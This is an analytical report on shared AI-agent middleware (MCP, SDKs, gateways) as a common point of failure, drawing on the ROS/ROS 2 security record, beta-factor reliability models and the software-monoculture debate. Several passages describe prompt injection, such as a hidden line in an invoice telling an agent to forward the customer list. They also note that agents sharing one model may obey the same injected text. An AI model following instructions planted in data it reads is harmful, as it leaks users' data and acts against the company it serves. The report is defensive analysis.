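# Shared agent middleware as a common point of failure: lessons from the security record of ROS and ROS 2

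## What agent middleware is, and why failures can happen together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. It might search a database, read the results and then draft an email. The model only takes in and puts out data such as text, so it needs other software, called agent middleware, to pass its choices to outside systems and return the results. Developers usually take much of this middleware ready-made: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to call outside tools and data sources; software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to work with that standard; and agent frameworks, which handle an agent's model calls, tools, memory and sequence of steps.

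Sharing these parts saves work and lets one company's agent use another company's tools, but a single flaw may then be present in many agents at once. It is hard to judge from agents alone whether such a flaw could disable or hijack many of them together, because MCP dates only from late 2024. Robotics has an older record. For about a decade, security researchers have studied the Robot Operating System (ROS) and its successor ROS 2, open-source frameworks that many robots run on. The comparison helps only if the two kinds of middleware work in similar ways, and in one respect they do not.

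### How a tool call travels

Suppose a company asks its agent which customers have overdue invoices. The *Architecture* chapter of the official Model Context Protocol specification (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It holds the conversation, connects to the model, and enforces security policy and consent. Inside the host are clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools, such as a search of the invoice database, and may run on the same machine or elsewhere on the internet.

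The client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The agent framework sends this list to the model along with the user's question. The request often goes through a model gateway, a service that forwards calls to one of several model providers and keeps the access keys and billing in one place. The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The framework hands these to the client, which sends them to the server as an MCP message. The server runs the search and returns the overdue invoices, usually as text. The client passes the text back to the model, which uses it to select the next step.

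At each stage the agent relies on something that other agents use too.

| Stage | Shared part |
|---|---|
| Installing the agent and its servers | Package registry, the public store from which developers fetch SDKs, frameworks and servers |
| Preparing the request and acting on the model's answer | Agent framework |
| Reaching the model | Model gateway, and the provider's hosted model |
| Writing and reading MCP messages | SDK, at the client's end and again at the server's |
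| Deciding what a valid message looks like | MCP specification |
| Running the tool | Hosted service, where one company runs the server for many customers |

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) released a version of the specification on 28 July 2026 that makes servers easier to host. Previously, a client and a server had to keep a session open. Now each request carries all the information a server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer. Each request also names its method and tool in a header, so a gateway can route or refuse it without reading the message body. In the same announcement, Enrico Toniato of the hosting company Manufact wrote that the firm runs thousands of MCP servers, and Tina Schuchman of Microsoft described a single MCP endpoint that brings many tools together. Such services give operators one place to manage access, but they also put one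 more program between many agents and their tools.

### How a robot command travels

The software on a robot that runs ROS is divided into separate programs called nodes. One node reads the laser scanner, another plans a route, and another drives the motors. To make the robot move, the planning node publishes velocity messages on a named channel, called a topic, and the motor node subscribes to that topic.

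In the original ROS, now called ROS 1, a special node called the master lets the two nodes find each other. The ROS developers explain in their technical overview that the motor node registers with the master as a subscriber and the planning node registers as a publisher. The master then sends the motor node the planning node's address. The motor node contacts the planning node, they agree on a way to exchange data, and the velocity messages then pass directly between them. The overview states explicitly that message data does not pass through the master, although *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, describes all network traffic as doing so. Because the master acts as a directory, nodes can no longer find one another if it stops, but those already connected can keep exchanging messages.

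The master accepts requests from any caller without verifying who it is. The overview illustrates this, though not as a warning, with a few lines in an ordinary Python session that read the state of the whole system and change one of its stored settings. This was tolerable for a robot on a closed laboratory network. ROS was developed in such laboratories, and *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that its designers did not at first have security in mind.

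ROS 2 uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard that several vendors implement. DDS programs find one another directly over the network, so ROS 2 has no master and avoids the central point of failure that the master created in ROS 1. *ROS on DDS* (Woodall, 2014) argued for adopting DDS before the ROS developers had settled on it. DDS would leave them less code to maintain, and its written specification allowed outsiders to audit the design or build their own versions. It was also already used in battleships, dams and space systems.

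In ROS 2, the same velocity command takes a different route. The planning node calls the ROS 2 client library, which passes the message through an interface layer to whichever DDS product the robot uses. That product puts the message into a standard network format and sends it, and the DDS product on the motor node's side unpacks it. Woodall wanted ROS 2 to work with any vendor's DDS, but also expected one "recommended and best-supported default". ROS 2's *Release Lyrical Luth*, the notes for the May 2026 version, gives the highest support tier to four products: Fast DDS, Connext, Cyclone DDS and Zenoh, which is not a DDS product. Fast DDS remains the default, as its maker, eProsima, confirmed in *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS*. The ROS 2 developers argue in *About Different Middleware Vendors* that supporting several products is a lot of work but keeps ROS 2 from depending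 on any one of them. An individual robot benefits from this choice only if someone makes it, because the standard installation includes Fast DDS and uses it unless the builder changes the setting.

ROS 2 removed the master, but its default settings still trust any program that connects. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain that DDS, by default, lets any program join the network without authentication, a check on who is connecting. Messages also travel unencrypted. DDS has optional protections against both problems, and SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 tools that enables and configures them. With SROS2, an operator sets up a certificate authority, which signs a digital certificate for each enclave, a group of nodes that share one set of credentials. Nodes that require authentication then reject connections from any program without a valid certificate. A signed permissions file lists the topics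 on which each participant may publish or subscribe. The operator can make an enclave cover one robot or a whole swarm, and robots in a swarm-wide enclave share credentials as well as code.

Some operators have also brought back a central service for speed. When every robot announces itself to every other, the messages can clog the network. The Fast DDS announcement *New Discovery Server* describes an optional server that handles these introductions instead and cuts discovery traffic by up to 93%, and presents it as a return to the convenience of the ROS 1 master. Operators can run several such servers, but the nodes again depend on a shared service.

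### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Both kinds of middleware connect programs that may have been written independently, and both are based on a written standard with more than one implementation. They also leave much of the security to whoever assembles the system. The operator has to turn on SROS2 in ROS 2, and the host has to enforce the boundaries between servers in MCP. Those servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another.

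Each also has hubs. A hub inside one machine differs from one shared by a fleet, which is a set of agents or robots that run in many places on some of the same software. If an MCP host crashes, one agent stops. If a ROS 1 master crashes, every robot registered with it loses its directory. That may be one robot, or several in the multi-robot systems that Deng and colleagues describe.

The most important difference is what a message can do when it arrives. ROS messages have a fixed layout, and when two ROS 1 nodes connect, they exchange a checksum of the message type so that both read the data in the same way. A motor node that receives a velocity uses it in a calculation. A forged velocity can still drive the robot into a wall, and a false laser scan can make it brake unnecessarily. But a velocity message cannot give the motor node a new purpose unless the node's code has a flaw that allows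 it.

An agent reads its messages more loosely. The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on its own reading of the context. The result of each call becomes part of that context. The specification also recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. This helps agents recover from mistakes, but it also exposes them to prompt injection, in which an agent reads a text as data but follows it as an instruction. If one of the overdue invoices contained a line telling the agent to forward the customer list, the SDK could deliver that line in a valid message, without any bug, and the agent might obey.

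A robot fleet and an agent fleet can both fail because of a flaw in shared middleware, but an agent fleet can also fail while the middleware works as designed. ROS's record can help estimate the risk of the first kind of failure, but it is much less useful for estimating the second.

### One cause, several failures

A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail from one shared cause. Reliability engineers, who have studied the problem since the 1970s, mainly in nuclear power, more often use the broader term "common cause failure" and treat common-mode failures as a subcategory. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that the field has never settled on one definition. The definitions they collect mostly agree that two or more units are out of action at the same time or within a short period, and that a shared cause is directly responsible. The fullest definition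 excludes cascades, in which one unit's failure brings down the next. Under that definition, a worm that spreads from agent to agent is a cascade, while a faulty update that stops a thousand agents overnight is a common-mode failure.

Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as an error in a specification or in the code. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several units to that fault, and their examples include "same software". Engineers can address the root cause by writing better code, or the coupling factor by having fewer units depend on the same code.

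Agent failures include outages, in which agents stop working, and hijacks, in which they keep working while somebody else decides some of what they do. A backup agent is a sensible defence against an outage, but it may increase the risk of a hijack, because an attacker who needs only one agent with access to the customer list now has two to choose from.

A shared vulnerability also does not mean that any system has been compromised. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a software failure as occurring when a hidden defect meets a trigger, the operating conditions that activate it. Identical copies of the software all contain the defect, but they fail together only if they also meet the trigger, and differences in their inputs or maintenance may spare some of them. In an attack,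 a person supplies the trigger and has to reach each system to do so. An agent with the vulnerable library may sit behind a firewall or never use the faulty feature. The number of vulnerable installations is therefore an upper limit on how many an attacker could compromise through that flaw.

Agents and robots can share software in four ways, and they differ in how a flaw spreads and in who can repair it.

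Products that follow the same specification share a design. Connext, Fast DDS and Cyclone DDS come from different makers, but all three implement the DDS standard. A weakness in the standard or its intended design is a specification flaw, and every faithful implementation inherits it. The July 2026 version of MCP fixed one such flaw. A client that used several authorization servers, the services that handle logins, could confuse which server had issued a login code. Authorization servers should now identify themselves when they send the code, and clients must check that identity before using the code. The maintainers mentioned no attack that had exploited the flaw. Fixing it required a change to the standard, and the developers of each client then had to adopt the new rule.

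Many installations run the same release, meaning the same version of a program or library. A mistake in that code, called an implementation flaw, affects everyone on the release but not necessarily anyone who runs a separately written product. People can share a release without knowing it. For example, a developer who picks mcp-use, an open-source framework from Toniato's company, also gets the official MCP SDK that it runs on. Operators can end up on different releases by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a dependency so that new releases do not install automatically. Pinning protects an operator from flaws introduced in new releases, but it also keeps out fixes for flaws in the pinned version.

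Copied code is harder to trace. The Model Context Protocol project publishes reference servers, and a developer can copy parts of one into a product with a different name. Any flaw in the copied code stays in that product until its developer fixes it separately, because updates go to people who installed the original package. A search for that package will not find the copy.

Finally, several agents may depend on the same running service, such as a model gateway, a hosted MCP server or, among robots, a shared ROS 1 master. When the service stops, everything that needs it stops at the same moment. An intruder who takes it over sits between its users and whatever they were trying to reach. But the company that runs the service can repair it once for everybody, while a library has to be updated on every machine that uses it.

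### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way of estimating how much shared causes matter. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Let Q be the chance that one unit fails in a given period. The model splits Q in two. A fraction β of it comes from shared causes, which strike every unit at once, and the remainder comes from causes that strike each unit separately:

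Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

In a hypothetical example, a fleet has 1,000 agents, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, and β is 0.1. The separate part of each agent's risk is then 1.8%, and the shared part is 0.2%.

The expected number of failures barely depends on β. Without shared causes, the operator should expect 1,000 × 2% = 20 failures a year. With β = 0.1, separate causes produce about 18. The shared cause has a 0.2% chance of producing 1,000, which adds an average of 2, so the total is again about 20. But β does change how the failures cluster. If the agents fail independently, nearly every year will have between 10 and 30 failures, and the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is negligible. With β = 0.1, that chance is 0.2%, or about once in 500 years. An operator who looked only at the yearly average could watch this fleet for decades without seeing any difference.

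The effect on backups is easier to notice. Suppose that an operator runs two agents so that one can take over from the other. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a year is 2% × 2% = 0.04%. With shared causes, both can fail separately or both can fail together:

chance that both fail ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ = (1.8%)² + 0.2% ≈ 0.23%

That is almost six times as high, although only a tenth of each agent's failures have a shared cause. Adding a third identical agent lowers the chance of losing every agent only slightly, from about 0.23% to about 0.20%, because it reduces only the chance that they all fail from separate causes. If the three failed independently, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.0008%.

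The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, all with the same invented 2%.

| β | Expected failures among 1,000 agents | Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Chance that a pair both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | practically nil | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | about 20 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | about 20 | 0.2% | 0.23% |
| 0.999 | about 20 | 2% | 2% |

The bottom row is plausible for software, although engineers usually choose a low β for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process their signals. Shorthill and colleagues adapted a different hardware checklist for software, raising the maximum from 0.3 to 0.999. Two copies of a program contain exactly the same mistakes, unlike two valves of the same make, which wear out at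 different times. If both copies receive an input that triggers a mistake, the second provides no backup.

The model assumes that a shared cause always takes down every unit, so it cannot represent a flaw that hits the 600 agents on one release and misses the 400 on another. That assumption fits a shared running service well but a shared library less well. Shorthill and colleagues address this by sorting units into overlapping groups according to what they share, each group with its own β. They had to rely on expert scoring for the values because data on shared software failures is scarce even in the nuclear industry. The model also doesn't account for attackers, who don't strike at random. An attacker who learns that a thousand agents have the same weakness has a reason to go after all of them in the same week, and a yearly rate taken from quiet years will not capture that. The model can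 still show how small a shared fraction is enough to undermine a backup, but it cannot supply that fraction for AI agents.

### How widely developers use MCP

A real estimate would also need the size of the fleet, but the headline public figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) count downloads. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs, which at the time were for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. The TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion total downloads. On the same day, Anthropic, the AI company where MCP began, put the monthly figure at over 400 million in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and added that downloads had grown fourfold that year.

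Download counts can overstate or understate how widely an SDK is used. Automated build systems often fetch a package again each time a programmer changes a line of code, so one small project can generate many downloads without ever going into use. Other packages also bring in the SDK as a dependency, whether or not any code calls it. Counts can be too low when a company downloads a package once, keeps it in an internal store and installs it on thousands of machines. One hosted server can also handle a huge number of users. Anthropic lists just over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its assistant Claude, and millions of people use them every day.

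ROS download counts were inflated in the same way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite about 600 million downloads between July 2020 and July 2021, but there were certainly fewer than 600 million robots running ROS. The MCP figures do show that a few SDKs are very widely used and that their use is growing quickly. Estimating how many agents a particular flaw could reach would require knowing how many run the affected release and how many of those an attacker can access.

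## Three views of shared middleware, and what divides them

Security specialists were arguing about shared software long before AI agents existed, and most of their positions fall under three views. The monoculture view is that sharing spreads failure, because one flaw exposes everyone who uses the software. The common-standard view is that sharing makes fleets safer, because more people check the software and one fix can protect all its users. The third view is that the decisive fault lies outside the shared middleware. Some who hold this view blame how operators configure and expose the software, and others blame the AI model that many agents share.

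### Sharing spreads failure

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, which one disease can destroy. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then made up about 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. The seven authors were security specialists. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned regulators about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, and much of the paper concerns Microsoft's conduct. But the authors wrote that the same reasoning would apply to any company with similar dominance.

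They argue that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or if it spreads from machine to machine. A government can identify the unique targets and pay experts to guard them. It can't do this for millions of ordinary computers, whose owners mostly know little about security. Those computers are also alike, so an attack that works on one will work on the next. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange between two security specialists, Daniel Geer added that an attacker facing identical machines has no decisions to make and only needs to find the ones not yet attacked.

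Geer and colleagues accept that spare machines protect against random faults, but spares with the same vulnerability don't help if the attack can reach them too. The beta-factor model gives the same result for two identical agents. Geer and colleagues worried most about cascades, which the strict definition of a common-cause failure excludes, but identical software is the coupling factor in both kinds of failure.

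Attackers also have more reason to study popular software, because finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it takes about as much work whether ten organisations use the software or ten thousand. If that work costs $100,000, to take an invented figure, it comes to $10,000 per victim for ten victims and $10 per victim for ten thousand, not counting the cost of reaching each one.

Shared flaws also make losses harder to insure. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would cost its owner $10,000 if it failed. If the failures are independent, an insurer would pay about $200,000 in an average year and rarely more than $300,000. If β is 0.1, the yearly average is the same, but about once in 500 years all 1,000 agents fail together and the insurer owes $10 million. The insurer has to hold reserves for that year or refuse to cover it. Geer and colleagues argue that the amount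 of cover a society needs depends on what would still work if the shared software failed everywhere. They want a company that locks its customers into a monoculture to take responsibility for such a failure.

Many of the people at risk never examined the software. Geer and colleagues compare the ordinary computer user to an airline passenger, who shouldn't need to understand aerodynamics. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar problem among businesses that use AI. A bank may not know about a risk because its supplier kept the information confidential or didn't know either. Some risks also appear only when parts from different suppliers work together. Reed and colleagues write about AI supply chains in general, but their description fits middleware well, since a company that buys a customer-service agent may not know which SDK it contains.

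Geer's co-author Bruce Schneier soon extended the argument beyond desktop computers. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, he said the danger had grown since 2003 because Windows had moved into mobile devices and embedded systems. The argument now extends to agent protocols as well. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2025) counted 10,000 active servers and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. Competing companies make these products, but a customer who switches between them still depends on the same protocol.

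Security firms therefore look for weaknesses in the protocol as well as in individual products. Akamai, a security and content-delivery company, found several weaknesses in earlier versions of MCP, including long-lived session identifiers. An attacker who obtained one of these identifiers could impersonate a logged-in user. Because the identifiers came from the protocol, the weakness extended beyond one company's product.

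Some of the 2003 argument applies less well to MCP. Geer and colleagues accused Microsoft of keeping its interfaces complex and undocumented so that competitors could not replace its products. MCP's specification is public, anyone may implement it, and since December 2025 it has belonged to a foundation that several competing companies support. This is close to what Geer and colleagues asked for, which was published interfaces and jointly developed specifications.

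They also wanted a rule that no operating system could run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government, and believed this would remove the monoculture risk. If the same rule applied to SDKs, an implementation flaw in one SDK would expose at most 500 of 1,000 agents. A flaw in the protocol specification would still expose all 1,000, because agents on different SDKs need a common protocol to work with the same tools.

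### Sharing makes fleets safer

Gerkey (2014), in *Why ROS 2?*, recalls that from 2007 the developers of ROS built almost all of their middleware from scratch, including the parts that let programs find one another and exchange messages. He gives four reasons for using existing software in ROS 2. Like Woodall, he wanted less code to maintain. The team would also get features beyond those it would have built itself, and would benefit when other people improved the software. When customers asked whether ROS was ready for serious use, the team could point to working systems that already relied on that software. None of these is strictly a security argument, but a small team with less code to maintain can check the rest more carefully.

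The ROS 2 developers later cited security more explicitly as a reason. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022), ROS 1 had no built-in security, and nearly all later attempts to fix its weaknesses involved compromises. The SROS project added security to ROS 1 but was difficult to maintain. To remove the master as a single point of failure, programmers had to patch the client library for each programming language separately. The ROS 2 team considered other communication software and chose DDS partly because it already had a security standard. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that this let ROS 2 stay flexible and still be secure, provided that people use the standard properly.

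This history supports the claim that home-made security is often worse, although it shows only what the developers expected of DDS, not how well it later performed. In his original proposal, Woodall also admitted some drawbacks. ROS would have to work within a design made for other purposes, and DDS users told him that its flexibility made it complex to configure. He also worried that DDS lacked a large community. On one leading vendor's forum, the company's own employees answered nearly all the questions. That weakens the argument from scrutiny, because a public specification lets outsiders check it but doesn't guarantee that many will.

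The case for MCP begins with the number of connections it saves developers from writing. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) calls this an "M×N problem" because connecting each of M applications separately to each of N tools takes M × N connections. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or M + N in total. For 20 applications and 50 tools, that means 70 implementations instead of 1,000.

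Anthropic says that a single standard also improves the security of connections across the ecosystem, but gives no measurements. The claim has some support, since 1,000 separate connections give developers 1,000 chances to make a mistake in the login code. There should be fewer mistakes in total with a single standard, but because most of the 70 replacements will probably use one of a few SDKs, each mistake in an SDK will affect more connections.

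A common standard also lets its maintainers correct a bad rule for everyone. Besides the check on login codes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers tightened several rules in the July 2026 version. A client must now tie its credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and must register again if a tool moves to a different one. A server may ask the user for input only while working on a request from that user's client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended. The new version also drops the protocol's session identifiers, and Akamai says this eliminates the attack that depended on stealing them.

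Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, traces MCP's new login rules to OAuth and OpenID Connect, established standards that let one service act for a user at another. MCP thus borrows its login security from specialists, much as ROS 2 borrowed from DDS.

Shared software can have shared tests too. A change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard now becomes final only after the project's conformance suite includes a matching test, and the maintainers use the same suite to grade the official SDKs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, explains in *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) that without such tests, developers interpret the specification differently, and the habits of the largest implementation can become the real standard. A conformance test shows whether an SDK follows the specification, but not whether the specification is safe. For that, the project relies on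 reviewers. Its Security Interest Group assesses reported threats and sends them to the people responsible for the affected part.

Critics of a protocol rely on the same advantage when they ask its maintainers to fix a flaw in the specification or SDK. The request makes sense only because one change there could protect many products. If a thousand companies had each written their own connector, critics would have to find and persuade all of them.

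Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, replied to the monoculture argument more directly. The US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and asked for expert advice in 2007. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) reported on the resulting workshop, and the two published their argument as an article in 2009. They agreed that identical computers let an attacker do more damage for less money, but objected that sharing affects different kinds of attack differently.

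| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of making every system alike | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the system | Makes the attack harder, because experts can prepare one careful setup | A fixed, locked-down configuration |
| Technology attack | A design or programming error in the software | Makes the attack more damaging, because every copy has the error | Automatic variation between copies |
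| Trust attack | One system's trust in another | Gives the attacker fewer ways in | Limits on what each system may do |

Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead. They expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds afterwards and wanted defences ready by then. But the workshop had no data on how often configuration mistakes led to attacks, so their advice depended on an assumption.

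The effect on trust attacks is the least obvious part of their argument. Suppose that each type of software has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use in a given year. If all the machines in an office run the same type, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting in. With five types whose flaws are independent, the chances are:

at least one type has a usable flaw: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

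all five types have one: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

Variety almost eliminates the chance that an attacker compromises every machine, each through a separate flaw, but it quadruples the chance that the attacker gets into at least one. If the machines trust one another, access to one may be enough to compromise the rest. This risk applies to a company whose agents accept work from one another without checks, and to a robot swarm whose members share credentials.

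Birman and Schneider recommended defending against technology attacks by varying copies of the same program, which is also different from buying several products. For example, a computer can place a program's data at random locations in memory each time it runs, so that an attack written for one copy crashes another instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider noted that this defence turns some hijacks into outages, works only with some probability, and can't correct a badly designed interface. They also noted that it did not cover interpreted languages, in which another program runs the code. That limit matters for agents because two of the most widely used MCP SDKs are for Python and TypeScript. Moving data around in memory does not correct mistakes in the logic of such code, and it has no effect on prompt injection. It is more useful for DDS products written in C or C++, because attacks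 on them often depend on the layout of memory.

Birman and Schneider also called successful standards a form of monoculture and told the Air Force to adopt them cautiously. Their disagreement with Geer and colleagues is therefore partly about which attacks are most common. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, assessed a similar plan for a common US government desktop and put more weight on technology attacks. It judged that the desktop would be easier to maintain but probably more vulnerable to malware and to attacks on previously unknown flaws.

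Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later qualified its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monocultures dangerous, but pointed out that two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings and updates. Those differences help to explain why even large worms infected only a small fraction of the machines they could have reached. He also thought that the 2003 argument had understated the cost of variety. One system secured by experts can be safer than two configured by less skilled staff, and adding a second product gives little protection compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that Andean farmers grow. Dave Aucsmith had made the point about cost in his exchange with Geer, arguing that airlines standardise their fleets to save money even though a design defect might then ground every aircraft.

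Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose using shared code as a defence. In *Application Communities*, many copies of a program monitor themselves for attacks and warn the others, which can use the warning because they run the same code. The benefit depends on the warning spreading faster than the attack, and on some copies surviving long enough to use it.

### The fault lies with operators

Operators have to make some decisions about middleware themselves, because its maintainers don't know where it will run. Operators decide whether outsiders can reach a robot's network, which tools an agent may call and what credentials it holds. A setting that is harmless in a closed laboratory may be dangerous in a hospital. On this view, a flaw in shared middleware becomes a disaster mainly when operators have left their systems open to it.

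Much of the official guidance divides the work this way. Macenski and colleagues describe ROS 2's security system as something designers configure with their own policies on who may communicate about what. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) is for developers, server operators and security professionals. Tabata expects companies to extend their existing management of credentials and trust to MCP. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), from a company that sells network security software, says more bluntly that the specification still does not cover an agent's identity, permission for each request, delegation or audit records, so these remain the operator's job.

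The July 2026 revision moved some work from the protocol to tool developers. A shopping tool, for example, may need to remember a customer's basket between requests. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, the tool can create an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that the tool's developer must limit what the identifier allows, check it and make it expire. If the tool accepts the identifier from anyone, a person who obtains it could use another customer's basket. Akamai likewise notes that developers now have to build secure ways to track such information. The change removed one shared weakness but brought back some of the home-made security code that a common standard was supposed to replace.

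Default settings are a harder case for the operator view. ROS 2 leaves security off by default, even when the necessary files are present. If an operator turns it on but sets up one participant incorrectly, that participant still starts without security features unless the operator has also chosen a stricter setting. Each operator is responsible for their own unprotected robot, but if thousands of operators leave the same default unchanged, the default is also a shared cause. A maintainer could protect many robots at once by changing it, though robots that rely on open connections might stop working.

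Reed and colleagues raise a related legal objection. They draw on an argument from earlier work that accountability makes sense only when someone both knows about a risk and can control it. An operator may lack that knowledge, that control or both if the risk comes from a component deep inside a purchased agent. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

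Those who blame operators can still favour more sharing. Birman and Schneider took configuration mistakes as a reason to give everyone the same expert-made setup. Other remedies include safer defaults, networks that outsiders cannot reach, and tools that detect exposed systems. None of these requires an operator to change the middleware or the AI model.

### The fault lies in the shared model

Suppose a company has done everything its suppliers recommended. Its agent uses an up-to-date SDK, every server has to authenticate, and no outsider can reach the network. A customer sends an invoice with a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it. Another company, whose agent uses a different framework and tools, receives the same invoice. If both agents use the same model, the instruction may work on both.

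Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the general problem "monoculture collapse". It occurs when agents that run on similar models have correlated vulnerabilities to the same inputs or situations. The report, from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers fleets controlled by a single organisation and is mostly about unreliable agents rather than attacks. It suggests ways to analyse the failure but does not estimate how likely it is. Measurements are needed to establish whether the same mechanism makes one malicious text work across many companies.

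They also describe a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of judging independently. This can weaken a common safeguard, in which one agent checks another's work before it sends an email or makes a payment. If both use the same model, the reviewer may miss an error for the same reason that the first agent made it, so this backup has a high β in the beta-factor model.

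Switching to a different SDK or using stricter authentication would not help much, because the harmful text can come from a legitimate server. An operator could use a different model for the reviewer, or have ordinary software block dangerous actions regardless of the model's output. The model's developer could also train it to resist instructions in such text, which would protect every agent that adopted the new version. This remedy also depends on sharing, so a mistake in the new version would reach the same agents.

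The operator and model explanations can both be true of the same incident, since an exposed server may let an attacker deliver the text and the model may then obey it. Changing the model would still leave the server exposed, and the agent could still receive such text by email after the company closed the server.

### Five questions that separate the views

One question that divides the three views is how far single flaws have reached. The monoculture view predicts that one flaw will sometimes stop or hijack systems at many unrelated organisations. A long list of vulnerable installations is weak evidence for this, because it shows only the maximum number of systems a flaw could affect. Confirmed failures at many operators from the same flaw would be much stronger evidence. If attackers compromised only the few systems that their owners had left open to the internet, that would support the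 operator view. The common-standard view would gain support if widely used middleware had fewer serious flaws than comparable software built in-house, and those flaws did not lead to large joint failures.

The operator view would also be stronger with evidence that many operators left authentication off and that attackers mostly succeeded against those systems. It would be weaker if attackers often got into systems whose operators had set up authentication correctly, since the flaw would then more likely be in the software or the model. Defaults complicate the comparison, because a sharp rise in the use of authentication after a maintainer turned it on by default would show that the earlier default had been a shared weakness and that a shared fix could work.

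Permissions matter once an attacker or a harmful instruction has got through. If middleware can reliably stop a misled agent from sending money or reading files it doesn't need, its maintainers could build that protection once for many agents, which would support the common-standard view. The monoculture view would be stronger if flaws in the permission system let attackers bypass it across many products. The model view would be stronger if most harmful actions were ones the agent had permission to take, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

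The common-standard view depends heavily on whether most users receive a repair before attackers can exploit the flaw. Geer and colleagues doubted that they would, because many ordinary users don't know how to install updates and some critical services can't risk installing them. If old releases and copied code stayed in use for months after a repair, one flaw could go on exposing many systems despite the maintainers' work. Records of who delayed would also matter. They would support the operator view if operators had ignored a clear warning and an easy update, and the monoculture view's objection to inherited choices if operators had never learned that they had the software.

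The remaining question is whether variety makes failures independent. If separately written SDKs or DDS products rarely had the same flaws, an operator could limit joint failures by using several, as Geer and colleagues recommended. If they often failed on the same inputs, using several would add cost but little protection, and the case for securing one product well would be stronger. The model view can be tested by comparing agents that differ in only one part. If it is right, agents with the same model but different middleware should fail together, and agents with the same middleware but different models should do so less often. If agents with different models failed together just as often, changing models would not protect a fleet, and operators would have to rely on limits outside the model.

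## How far flaws in ROS 2's communication layer reached

In November 2021, researchers from four companies disclosed 13 vulnerabilities in the products that carry ROS 2's messages. Trend Micro and TXOne sell network security, Alias Robotics sells protective software for robots, and ADLINK leads the development of Cyclone DDS. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, published by Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues in 2022, gives the full account. It describes their tests of six separately written DDS products and their reading of the standard behind them. The results can be used to compare a flaw in a shared standard with flaws in single products.

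### How the researchers looked for flaws

Fast DDS, Cyclone DDS and OpenDDS are open source, so the researchers could read the code. For Connext, CoreDX and Gurum DDS, they had only the compiled programs that come with trial licences. They concentrated on the Real-Time Publish-Subscribe protocol (RTPS), which all DDS products use to exchange messages, because each product has to unpack whatever reaches it over the network.

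The researchers began by writing a tool that parses and builds RTPS messages. While they were experimenting with it, a DDS program started sending traffic to an outside address unrelated to their test. They had assumed that the standard kept such traffic on the local network, but when they reread it, they saw that the program was complying with it.

They found the remaining flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. They fuzzed network messages and the configuration files that most DDS products read. Finally, they spent a month scanning the public internet for DDS programs, using a scanner they built because existing search services worked poorly with the way DDS programs find one another.

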